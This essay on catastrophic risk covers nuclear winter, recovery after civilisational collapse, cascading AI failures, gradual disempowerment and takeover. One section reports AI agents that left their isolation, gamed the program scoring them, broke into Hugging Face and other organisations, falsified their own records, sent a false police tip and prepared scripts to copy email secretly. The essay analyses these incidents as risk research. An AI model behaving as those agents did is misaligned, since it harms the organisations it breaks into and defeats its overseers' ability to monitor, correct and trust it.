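Even the largest nuclear war in Xia's study would leave more than a billion people alive, and Australia and New Zealand could, in theory, still feed themselves. Xia's figures are therefore consistent with RAND's conclusion about extinction, but that conclusion offers little reassurance about outcomes short of extinction.

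Some writers describe the danger more strongly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* compares the result to the event that wiped out the dinosaurs, but it predicts that most humans would die, not all. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a study in the *Lancet* that treats nuclear war as a low-likelihood extinction threat. Showing that nuclear war could kill everyone would require an explanation of what would kill the last people in the places that cooled least, and the famine models do not provide one.

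### How much soot would rise?

The other dispute is over whether nuclear winter would happen at all. The researchers behind the high estimates, many of them at Rutgers University, expect burning cities to create firestorms, whose heat draws in air from all sides and drives smoke upwards. A team led by Jon Reisner at the Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that very little soot would climb high enough to stay aloft, so the effect on the climate would be slight.

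The Rutgers side objected that the Los Alamos team had modelled an area with too little to burn. According to a commenter on *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter*, Los Alamos has since continued to find firestorms highly unlikely, even with very high fuel loads. The commenter thinks the few existing studies take such different approaches that nobody should be very confident of either answer.

We can't tell from history how much soot a nuclear war would produce. The bombing of Hiroshima started a firestorm but the bombing of Nagasaki did not, and both bombs were far smaller than most modern warheads. Modern cities contain more concrete than Hiroshima did, but also more plastic and fuel. The amount of soot would also depend on which targets were hit, so even a perfect model of fire would leave a wide range of possible outcomes.

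If Los Alamos is right, a nuclear war might not kill a tenth of humanity. Xia and colleagues put the direct deaths in their largest war at about 360 million, less than half of that threshold. The breakdown of trade could still cause famine, since many countries import food, fertiliser or fuel. But the most obvious way for an ordinary war to become a global catastrophe would be much less likely. Both sides are reasonable, and much of the disagreement over whether nuclear war could ruin civilisation is about how smoke behaves above a burning city.

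### Food without much sunlight

Stored food would not last through a nuclear winter, because the cold and dark could continue for years. People would have to grow or make food in other ways. Xia and colleagues left most of these out of their estimates, including greenhouses, cold-tolerant crops, and unusual foods such as seaweed, mushrooms and protein from bacteria.

David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce made the case for foods that need little sunlight in *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014). For example, mushrooms can grow on dead trees, and some bacteria can turn natural gas into protein. Denkenberger later founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which researches how quickly people could produce such food after a catastrophe.

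In 2024, Florian Jehn and colleagues modelled how seaweed would grow after a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the air. It would still grow in tropical seas, and production could reach the equivalent of 45% of the world's food needs in around nine months. But seaweed contains so much iodine that people could get only a modest share of their calories from it, so much of the harvest would have to be fed to animals or made into fuel.

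Rationing would help too, as would feeding people the grain that now goes to livestock. If most countries did these things and kept trading, the death toll could be billions lower than in Xia's worst case. But growing seaweed on that scale takes ropes, boats, fuel and skilled workers. Governments with surplus food would also have to share it during the worst emergency in history. Arnscheidt and colleagues noted that governments often restrict exports after price rises much smaller than those such an emergency would cause.

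So the toll of a nuclear winter would depend partly on what people chose to do. Emergency food makes a good outcome possible and preparation look very worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the world would get through without an active effort to prevent catastrophe.

### Could the survivors stay alive?

Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who has written about nuclear war and civilisational collapse, asked in 2020 whether a collapse would lead directly to extinction within about a generation. She judged extinction exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity died but buildings, roads and the climate were undamaged. She judged it very unlikely if 90% died, much of the infrastructure was wrecked and the climate cooled severely. She judged it fairly unlikely if 99.99% died, with severe damage to infrastructure and a temporary change in climate.

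These are judgements, but simple arithmetic shows why she found it hard to see how collapse would lead to extinction. If a disease killed 99.99% of people within a few weeks, each survivor would be left with the stores of 10,000 people. A three-month stock of food for the whole population would, on paper, last the survivors 2,500 years. Nearly all of it would spoil long before then, but they would have years rather than weeks to learn to farm. They would also have tools, seeds, clothes and more houses than they could use.

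A famine is different, because people eat the stored food before they die. The survivors of a nuclear winter might face a cold climate with no stored food left. There would probably be more of them, though, and some would have kept producing food throughout.

Being spread out makes people less likely to all die in a single disaster, but it also makes it harder for survivors to start again. If one person in 10,000 survived, a city of a million would have about 100 people left and a village would usually have none. Those 100 would have to find one another and cooperate, perhaps with few doctors or farmers among them. Some groups would fail, but humanity would die out only if all of them failed, in many different places and climates. A few thousand people in one favourable region might be enough for humanity to survive.

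RAND's worry about the next disaster matters over a longer period, because survivors would remain vulnerable while their numbers recovered. If 800,000 survivors increased by 1% a year, they would need about 930 years to reach today's population. At 0.1% a year, which is closer to growth rates before industrialisation, they would need about 9,200 years.

But our ancestors survived in a similar position for most of their history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used that record to calculate an upper limit on the risk of natural extinction, which comes to about 10% over 9,200 years, or about 1% if we count the whole history of the genus *Homo*. RAND's worry is reasonable, but natural disasters alone would probably not kill all the survivors. We can't use that record to judge the dangers that a collapsed industrial civilisation might leave behind, such as engineered diseases that still infected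 people.

### The case for recovery

Rodriguez's analysis does not show whether the survivors would rebuild. She explicitly set aside the chance that they would stay at a low level of technology forever or end up in a permanent dystopia.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that civilisation could recover without restoring today's institutions or technologies, as long as people keep or regain the capacity for a viable future. A collapse that took 2,000 years to repair would be an immense disaster for the people who lived through it, but not an existential catastrophe.

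History gives some reason to think that survivors could rebuild civilisation. People in several parts of the world began to farm independently, and cities and writing also appeared more than once, so these steps don't seem to need extraordinary luck. Survivors would also start with crops and animals that took their ancestors thousands of years to breed.

Survivors would also have knowledge and materials. People took a very long time to discover that germs cause disease, but the idea can be passed on in one sentence. Millions of books exist in thousands of places, and even a school textbook would contain ideas that the best ancient thinkers lacked. The ruins of cities would hold huge amounts of steel, copper and aluminium already extracted from ore. Survivors could not repair a chip factory, but they could copy a bicycle, a water pump or an electric motor by studying one.

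Survivors would be less certain to redevelop industry than farming. The Industrial Revolution started once, in Britain, and spread from there. It may have been a lucky accident, or it may have spread too fast for anyone else to industrialise independently, and we can't tell which from a single case. But survivors would know that industry was possible and roughly how it worked, unlike the first inventors.

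### The case against

The first industrial societies ran on coal that lay close to the surface, and people have since burned much of it. Oil once came from shallow wells but now often requires drilling under the sea. A society that lost its advanced machinery might be unable to reach the fuel it needed to rebuild that machinery.

A shortage of easily accessible fossil fuels would seriously hinder recovery from a collapse, but perhaps not prevent it. Some large coal deposits are still near the surface, and people can smelt iron with charcoal, as Brazilian producers do today. Water and wind can power machines and generate electricity. Recovery without fossil fuels would probably be slower, and the supply of wood might limit the size of early industry. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that people should leave easily accessible coal in the ground partly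 for this reason. If they don't, a collapse in 200 years could be harder to recover from than one today.

Knowledge would also decay. Survivors would spend the first decades finding food, and their children might have little use for a chemistry book. Paper rots, and anything stored only on a server would disappear almost at once. How much knowledge survived would depend a good deal on whether communities could support a few teachers and copyists before the last people with technical training died.

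Past recoveries are encouraging, but they relied on societies or institutions that had survived. When the Roman Empire fell in the west, its eastern half survived, and scholars in the Islamic world preserved and extended much of ancient science. Europeans later learned from both. After the Black Death, the survivors still had governments, trade and farms. No collapse has ever affected everyone at once, so there is no example of recovery from one.

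A rebuilt civilisation might also have worse values. A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* agrees that nuclear war poses little direct risk of extinction, but argues that a war that wrecked today's nuclear powers could disrupt international cooperation and "reroll" the good features of modern liberal democracy that came about partly by luck. If the abolition of slavery or the spread of elections depended on particular people and events, they might not happen again.

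The values and institutions that emerge after a collapse could also be better than today's. Much of present-day politics is bad, and nobody knows whether the current path leads anywhere good. But the people who did best in a violent collapse would often be those most willing to take food from others, and they might shape the institutions that came next. A change for the worse therefore seems rather more likely than a change for the better. It might not be permanent, since values have changed enormously over the past few centuries and could change again.

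Civilisation could also be ruined without collapsing first. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), Benjamin Boudreaux worries that AI could be a slow-moving catastrophe that weakens the institutions people need for meaningful lives. His colleague Jonathan Welburn describes a worst case in which the owners of new technology hold nearly all wealth and power, but he expects this to be temporary, even if the harm lasts for generations. They disagree more about whether people could recover than about how bad things could get.

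### Collapse times no recovery

If extinction is unlikely, the main route from a disaster to an existential catastrophe is a collapse that nobody ever repairs. Its probability is a product:

P(permanent ruin through collapse) = P(collapse) × P(no recovery, given collapse)

The table shows the result for a few illustrative values.

| Chance of collapse | If 1% of collapses are permanent | If 10% are | If 50% are |
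|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |

Two people who agree about nuclear strategy and soot, and who both put the chance of collapse at 5%, could still put the chance of permanent ruin at one in 2,000 and one in 40, if one thinks civilisation has a 1% chance of never recovering from a collapse and the other thinks it has a 50% chance. The chance of recovery is also the factor with the least evidence behind it. We have records of smaller wars and epidemics, but only analogies for recovery from a global collapse.

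If recovery also requires decent values, the second factor becomes u + (1 − u)w, where u is the chance that the survivors never rebuild and w is the chance that, if they do, the collapse has left them with permanently worse values. If u is 5% and w is 10%, the total is 14.5%, and about two-thirds of it comes from worse values. Showing that survivors would have enough coal and metal to rebuild may therefore address only the smaller part of the problem.

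Repeated collapses make it worse. Suppose that each civilisation has a chance c of collapsing before it becomes safe for good, and that each collapse has a chance u of being permanent. If it isn't permanent, people rebuild and face the same odds again. The total chance of permanent ruin, x, must then satisfy:

x = c(u + (1 − u)x)

which gives

x = cu / (1 − c(1 − u))

With u = 10%, raising c from 50% to 90% increases the chance of ruin in a single round from 5% to 9%, but increases the chance over repeated rounds from about 9% to about 47%. So if civilisations usually collapse, even a high chance of recovering each time offers little protection in the long run. The model assumes that survivors learn nothing from the previous collapse, which overstates the risk, and that fuel never becomes scarcer, which understates it.

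The two factors in the product are also linked, because whatever causes a collapse may also damage the means of recovery. A pandemic that left cities standing might allow a fairly quick recovery. A nuclear war could destroy factories, cool the climate and, as the commenter on nuclear risk warns, lead to the release of biological weapons when defences against them were already ruined. An average chance of recovery would be too low for the pandemic and too high for the war, and the war is the one a government might start for ordinary reasons.

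## Could AI cause a catastrophe that nobody and no system was aiming at?

No technical accident has ever killed close to a tenth of humanity. AI could make such an accident more likely, because companies and governments are giving it work that many other things depend on. A catastrophe might then happen even though every person and AI system involved was only trying to do a narrower job. It could come suddenly, if errors spread from one automated system to the next, or build up over years, if many smaller harms left society too weak to cope with an ordinary shock. People could also lose their influence over the economy and the state so gradually that they noticed too late to get it back.

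One reason to think the world is robust is that people notice harm and correct it, as they did with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. They can do this only if they find out about the harm, have time to act, and still control the institutions that would act. AI could interfere with each of these conditions.

### Errors that spread in seconds

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell put the temporary loss from this "flash crash" at over $1 trillion in *TASRA* (2023), which classifies AI's risks to whole societies by whose actions cause them. They use the crash as an example of harm for which nobody in particular is responsible. The trading programs involved belonged to many companies, and nobody had planned how they would interact.

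American regulators traced the sequence in a joint report that September. An investment company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though few buyers wanted to keep the contracts. As prices fell, many other firms' systems stopped trading, and some shares sold for a penny.

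Then an automatic safeguard halted futures trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to recover, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a trader in London with manipulating the same futures market that day, and he later pleaded guilty. He was trying to make a profit rather than cause a crash, and people still dispute how much he contributed to it.

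AI agents could set off a similar chain outside finance. One system makes an error, a second acts on the error as if it were fact, and that action changes the data other systems use. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, describes how errors can grow as systems build on each other's flawed output.

If many organisations use the same AI model, an error does not even need to travel. An input that misleads the model in one hospital or bank will probably mislead it in the others, which makes the model a source of common-cause failure. Shared models can also weaken the checks. Suppose that a model makes a serious error in one case in 100, and that an independent checker misses one error in ten. One case in 1,000 then gets through. If the checker is a copy of the same model, it may be blind to most of the errors for the same reason that the first copy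 made them. If it is blind to 80% of them and misses a tenth of the rest, the share that gets through is:

0.01 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.0082

That is about one case in 120. The 80% is invented, and a company could lower it by using a different model or a simple test without AI. But a second opinion from the same model may be worth much less than it seems.

People could still step in if the damage spread slowly enough. If it doubles every d minutes and they take T minutes to stop it, then:

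damage when it stops = initial damage × 2^(T/d)

If the damage from a failure doubles every ten minutes, it will be 64 times its initial size when someone responds after an hour. If it doubles every minute, the failure will have reached everything it can long before then. CrowdStrike's faulty update did its damage before the company could withdraw it.

So when failures are very fast, the limits that people set beforehand matter far more than how they respond. The pause in 2010 worked because it needed no human decision. But automatic protection can also backfire, as it did in the Iberian blackout. An automatic safeguard works well if its designers foresaw the kind of failure it would face, which is hard to do when AI systems are new and interact in new ways.

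The flash crash is weak evidence for a global catastrophe, though. Exchanges can cancel trades after a crash, but the deaths from a famine can't be undone. A cascade that killed a tenth of humanity would also have to disrupt food, water or power across much of the world for months. Christiano, whose exchange with a commenter introduced the claim about active effort, describes a scenario closer to this in his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). A war, natural disaster or cyberattack pushes a few automated systems outside the conditions they were trained for. Their failures worsen the shock, which causes more systems to fail, and frightened people make mistakes too. He finds it hard to see how people could cope without AI unless they had already made a large and perhaps very expensive effort to depend on it less.

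That scenario requires much deeper dependence on AI than exists today. People could still run farms, hospitals and power stations without AI, though less efficiently. So for now, a sudden cascade could plausibly cause very expensive disruption but is unlikely to cause mass death. That would change if people let the older methods disappear, which is the kind of loss Manheim worries about.

### Many small harms and one ordinary shock

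Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis is that familiar harms from AI, such as manipulation, fraud, surveillance and unemployment, could gradually weaken society until it can't survive a shock that it would once have absorbed. Most writers on existential risk from AI have instead imagined a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control.

The process starts when various AI systems each do limited damage in one area. The damage spreads to whatever depends on those areas, and harms from different areas make each other worse. For example, people who have lost their jobs may be more receptive to propaganda, and a public that distrusts its government is harder to help. Society becomes less able to correct itself, so new problems last longer. Eventually a modest disturbance causes a collapse from which society does not recover.

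Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of all wealth, and people can no longer tell real recordings from fakes. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, distrust makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

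The catastrophe in this example isn't entirely undirected, because it starts with an orchestrated attack and ends in war. But a solar storm like the one that missed the Earth in 2012 could cause huge blackouts without an attack, and a society in that condition might handle them just as badly.

A simple model makes the hypothesis more precise. Let D be the accumulated damage on a scale from 0 to 100. AI adds a units of new damage each year. People repair almost 20% of the existing damage each year when there is little of it, but a smaller share as it mounts up, and none at all when D reaches 100:

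change in D per year = a − 0.2 × D × (1 − D/100)

If a is below 5, the damage settles at a level where repairs keep up. But above a second, higher level, repairs fall behind and the damage keeps growing. A shock is fatal if it pushes the damage from the first level past the second.

| New damage per year | Damage settles at | Repairs fall behind above | Shock needed for collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
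| 1.8 | 10 | 90 | 80 |
| 3.2 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| 4.2 | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| 4.8 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| More than 5 | It never settles | – | None |

From the first row to the fourth, the yearly flow of harm rises less than threefold, but the shock needed for collapse falls by three quarters. People would notice life getting worse but might not realise how close they were to the limit.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the assumption that damage reduces the ability to repair. If people repaired 20% of the damage each year, however much there was, then with 4.8 of new damage a year the total would settle at 24, and no single shock would cause a permanent collapse. So the hypothesis depends on whether AI's harms weaken the institutions that fix things. Some plausibly do, such as widespread fake evidence, which would make it harder for journalists, courts and voters to learn what has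 gone wrong. Other harms, such as a biased hiring program, can be serious but leave those institutions able to deal with them. AI could also speed up repairs, for example by finding software faults or helping to develop vaccines.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing COVID-19's disruption of economies everywhere. That explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. Governments, trade and science all survived COVID-19. She gives no probability for her scenario, and accepts that researchers don't yet know how to tell when a society is nearing the threshold.

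The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like Kasirzadeh's include only feedback that makes the danger worse. He says they show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real people reinterpret their situation, organise and fight back. This is a little unfair, because her diagram of mounting damage allows for local recoveries, and she mentions citizens who resist surveillance, although their governments respond by watching them more closely. But he is right that she assumes the recoveries will be too weak, without showing why. Until someone does, accumulation is a good reason to worry about how well society would handle other disasters, but a weaker reason to expect AI's everyday harms to end civilisation.

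### Losing influence without a fight

Institutions could also keep running but stop serving people. In the first part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano argues that machine learning is much better at achieving goals that people can easily measure than at achieving what they actually want. For example, it is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade people than to help them work out what is true.

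As AI systems get better at meeting these targets, the targets become a worse match for what people wanted. Companies raise their profits by manipulating customers and regulators, and police forces make people feel safe by suppressing complaints. At first, people notice and choose better targets. But eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct without AI, and the AI they use to correct it also has a measurable target.

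*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why institutions might let this happen. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers. Governments need taxpayers and officials, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who could refuse an order.

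If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that kept relying on humans would fall behind. People would lose their wages, and governments would have less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and answer to them less.

Fixing a problem in one area can also create a weakness in another. A government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising to prevent limits on AI. Each decision could look sensible to whoever made it, and no AI system would need to plan the result. In a milder outcome, people remain rich but lose their say over what the economy is for. In a more severe one, AI-run industries outbid people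 for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

Critch and Russell tell a similar story about a "production web". Managers use AI to automate their own jobs, and automated companies prefer to trade with companies that respond as quickly as they do. Companies in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing eventually form a loop that needs no human input. Auditors learn little because the companies keep few records that a person can follow, and even board members can't tell whether the companies still serve humanity. By the time everyone agrees that they don't, people rely on the companies for basic needs, and the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

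### Would people notice in time?

People would notice gradual disempowerment, at least at first. Hundreds of millions of them would know they had lost their jobs, and they could still vote. Armies and police forces would still consist mostly of humans. This makes Jedlička's objection stronger here than it is against Kasirzadeh, because people would have a clear grievance and the means to act on it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that any country or company that held back would lose out to its competitors. That seems right if only one country acts, but less so if the largest few agree on limits.

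People have years to change course if they lose their income well before they lose political power, but they may have very little time if AI takes over policing, administration and the news at about the same time as it takes their jobs. Critch and Russell point out that societies still find the fossil fuel industry hard to regulate, although it depends on human workers and customers. An industry that needed neither could presumably resist regulation for longer.

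Feedback also fails if AI systems control what people see. Christiano includes the appearance of prosperity among the targets AI systems might pursue, so a government could receive excellent reports about a country in decline. But people can still tell when they are hungry or when a relative has died, whatever the official figures are. They would find it much harder to tell whether they still control their society, which is probably why Christiano thought the world less robust against takeover than against extinction.

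Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on Christiano's essay, doubts that a long decline of this kind would be stable. He expects that people who still had fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and to reverse harms such as manipulative social media. If they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly all their control over the future. His argument is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be long and comfortable, but it is less useful for predicting how the decline would end, since it allows for both a full recovery and a complete loss of control.

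Resistance could itself be a disaster. Jedlička expects AI to provoke serious social conflict, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist, because people act on what they think is coming. A belief that rivals are about to gain decisive power could start a war, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail. In Critch and Russell's story, even the best outcome involves shutting down the production web, which brings decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. So people may well respond to the loss of influence, but a late response could cause a by-product catastrophe.

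### A takeover without a plan

Gradual disempowerment, if completed, would leave AI systems that don't share human values in permanent control. That would be an unplanned takeover, so it doesn't count against the claim that only active effort could cause a catastrophe short of takeover.

Christiano's story also ends in takeover. Shulman complained that its wording made people imagine a future without robot armies. Christiano agreed that AI control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence, and that a robot takeover would follow soon after people lost control, perhaps within about a year. The AI systems in the second part of his essay also act more purposefully than those in the first. Training might produce systems that seek influence for themselves, and after a large automation failure those systems would remain, too capable for people to remove. He sees this as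 the main difference from an ordinary accident.

People can lose control of AI systems that follow their instructions, as those in *Gradual Disempowerment* may all do. One could object that it is odd to describe such systems as having alien values, but a company run by obedient AI can still pursue profit at everyone's expense. If nobody can change the AI's instructions, people have lost control as much as if it had disobeyed them.

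The same process could also end short of a takeover. A small group of people might keep control of the AI systems and use them to rule everyone else permanently, without needing human soldiers or taxpayers. That would be an existential catastrophe even though humans were still in control. Someone would probably have sought that power, but each step towards it could have had an ordinary commercial or military purpose. Alternatively, the automated systems might fail together and stay broken, leaving a collapsed society whose people had forgotten how to manage without them.

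Two people who expect the same future can disagree about how robust the world is because they define "takeover" differently. Someone who thinks of takeover as a sudden seizure of power may count gradual disempowerment as a non-takeover catastrophe, and will then judge the world much less robust than someone who counts gradual disempowerment as a takeover.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly broke into computer systems that nobody had asked them to enter. In the largest known attack, between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR published the findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning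 and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve. The company meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many looked for ways to fool the program that scored their work. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to find out how the scoring program worked.

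Smaller cases preceded this one. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists a Gemini model that broke into three companies in May and an OpenAI research agent that accessed an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations since April, during tests that mistakenly gave them internet access. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, one model reached a real business whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. Another uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by September.

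Companies have reported more incidents since then. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent police in Philadelphia a false murder tip and submitted a federal form against instructions (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). On 20 October, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, about 40 agents probed the website of the research organisation Epoch AI. A company studying AI behaviour had deliberately given them an impossible task and told them never to give up. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them.

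It is hard to say how fast such incidents are increasing. Hindustan Times reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, or about 340 in total, up from a previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a security company's list of only 59 incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says that METR had documented 44. The three counts must cover very different things. A rising count could also mean that more people use agents or that more people report what agents do.

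### Accident or effort?

OpenAI caused the attack on Hugging Face by accident, through impossible tasks and poor isolation, but Hugging Face still faced hundreds of persistent intruders. The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assignment and joined in anyway.

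Both descriptions are accurate, so incidents like this don't fit neatly into either category, accident or effort. No person wanted the attack, but it had a purpose, which was much narrower than the harm it caused. If agents caused a global catastrophe this way, it would be closest to a by-product catastrophe, though, unusually, every human involved would regard it as an accident.

If a badly designed task can set hundreds of agents to work on something nobody wanted, active effort can begin by accident. This makes it less reassuring to claim that only active effort could cause a catastrophe. The claim is reassuring because few people want to cause one, and those who do have trouble finding competent help.

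It also weakens RAND's conclusion that extinction requires intent, since that conclusion is more convincing if accidents can't adapt. Unlike a flood, some of these agents looked for another way in when they were blocked. However, an agent trying to raise its test score has no reason to hunt down people on remote islands. This kind of persistence makes large accidental damage more likely, but it adds much less to the risk of extinction.

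### Why the damage was limited

None of these incidents came anywhere near a global catastrophe. The reported harm was mostly stolen data, deleted records and compromised systems, partly because the agents had little use for destruction and partly because many of them were in tests that ended. METR found that the Hugging Face attack wound down after many of the agents' runs stopped on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July, so its monitoring didn't end the attack. The problem was wider than one attack. Redwood Research notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise the company's own infrastructure after 13 July.

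The limited damage is therefore decent evidence that agents with narrow aims don't automatically cause destruction on a huge scale, but much weaker evidence that people would stop them in time if they did. We can also infer little from it about agents in banks, power grids or armies, where they might run for months and a mistake could do physical harm. Russell told a conference in November that similar losses of control "could easily occur in financial markets". The flash crash shows that simpler programs can quickly cause trouble there, but also that well-placed limits can contain it.

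The investigation shows how automation complicates feedback. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also researched ways to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsified passages. People still reconstructed most of what happened, but only because OpenAI gave outsiders unusual access.

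Feedback is slower and less complete when companies don't do this. In the security company's list of 59 incidents, the median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days. Fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the cause. Other companies can't correct a fault they haven't heard about, and 70 days is a long time when new models appear every few weeks.

Christiano worried in 2019 that people might not act on the danger without a clear warning, and that if they were good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one. One of the investigators wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. It is easier to accept that the attack was a major warning shot than that it might be the last, since agents have kept misbehaving and companies have kept disclosing it.

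People have also begun to respond. Some American banks are reportedly restricting what their agents can access and reviewing how to stop them. In September, the leaders of Finland and Norway called for mandatory testing before release and a legal ban on systems that fail. Someone who thinks the world is robust would predict this kind of correction. But people still run the banks and governments, and correction would be much harder if those institutions already depended on the agents they needed to restrain.

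## Does AI make deliberate destruction cheaper?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted without anyone's orders, but people can also send agents after targets they choose. If only active effort could cause a catastrophe, our safety depends on that effort staying rare. It has been rare so far because the few people who want mass death usually lack both the skill to cause it and skilled helpers. AI probably won't change the number of such people much, but it could give them the skill or do the work of the helpers they can't find.

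### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be an invention that ruins the civilisation that makes it. He thinks we have avoided one by luck, and that we cannot undo an invention once we have made it.

He illustrates a black ball by imagining that physicists in the 1930s had found an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would have failed because other physicists would have made the same discovery. No government could have removed all the glass and metal from the world. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, but nobody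 knew that in advance.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. States also can't reliably solve global problems together, especially when their security is at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

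He describes four types of vulnerability, which cover all three readings of "active effort":

| Type | Bostrom's example | Who causes the devastation | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nuclear weapons | A few people who want destruction | Intended |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that would disarm the enemy | Powerful states with a strong incentive to attack | By-product |
| 2b | Global warming several times worse than the real thing | Huge numbers of people who each do a little harm for some benefit | Undirected |
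| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Researchers who misjudge the danger | Undirected |

Scarce effort protects us mainly against Type 1. It offers little protection against Type 2a, because powerful states already have the means and hold back because they lack a good enough reason to use them.

A Type 1 technology can be extremely easy to use and moderately destructive, or moderately easy to use and extremely destructive. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear weapon in a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could make a pathogen that killed billions, one such group would be enough to cause a catastrophe. This is why most of the worry about easy destruction is about biology.

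### Could aligned AI make this worse?

*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) applies Bostrom's idea to artificial superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. Nielsen argues that a deep understanding of nature can be used for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics, for instance, helped produce modern medicine and materials, but also nuclear weapons. An AI that made many helpful discoveries would therefore make dangerous ones too, perhaps including a "recipe for ruin", a cheap, easy-to-make technology that could kill nearly everyone.

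An aligned AI might refuse to share such a recipe, but Nielsen expects armies, open-source groups and others to use much the same techniques to build versions with fewer restrictions. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic pathogen. Refusals would keep the recipe from an attacker only if everyone who controls a capable system restricted it.

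Nielsen also thinks that alignment research speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities by making AI easier to sell. His example is a method Christiano helped develop, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. This made ChatGPT polite enough to become a mass product, and its success helped start a very expensive race. In this scenario, humans stay in control of AI, so solving the problem of AI takeover would not prevent the catastrophe.

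The reply that Nielsen takes most seriously is that people will respond to dangers when they appear, as they did with the ozone layer. They can control laboratory equipment, screen orders for genetic material and use the police, and they will have AI to help them. He answers that this works only if the dangers grow slowly enough for institutions to keep up. Experts can be badly wrong, as Admiral William Leahy was when he assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

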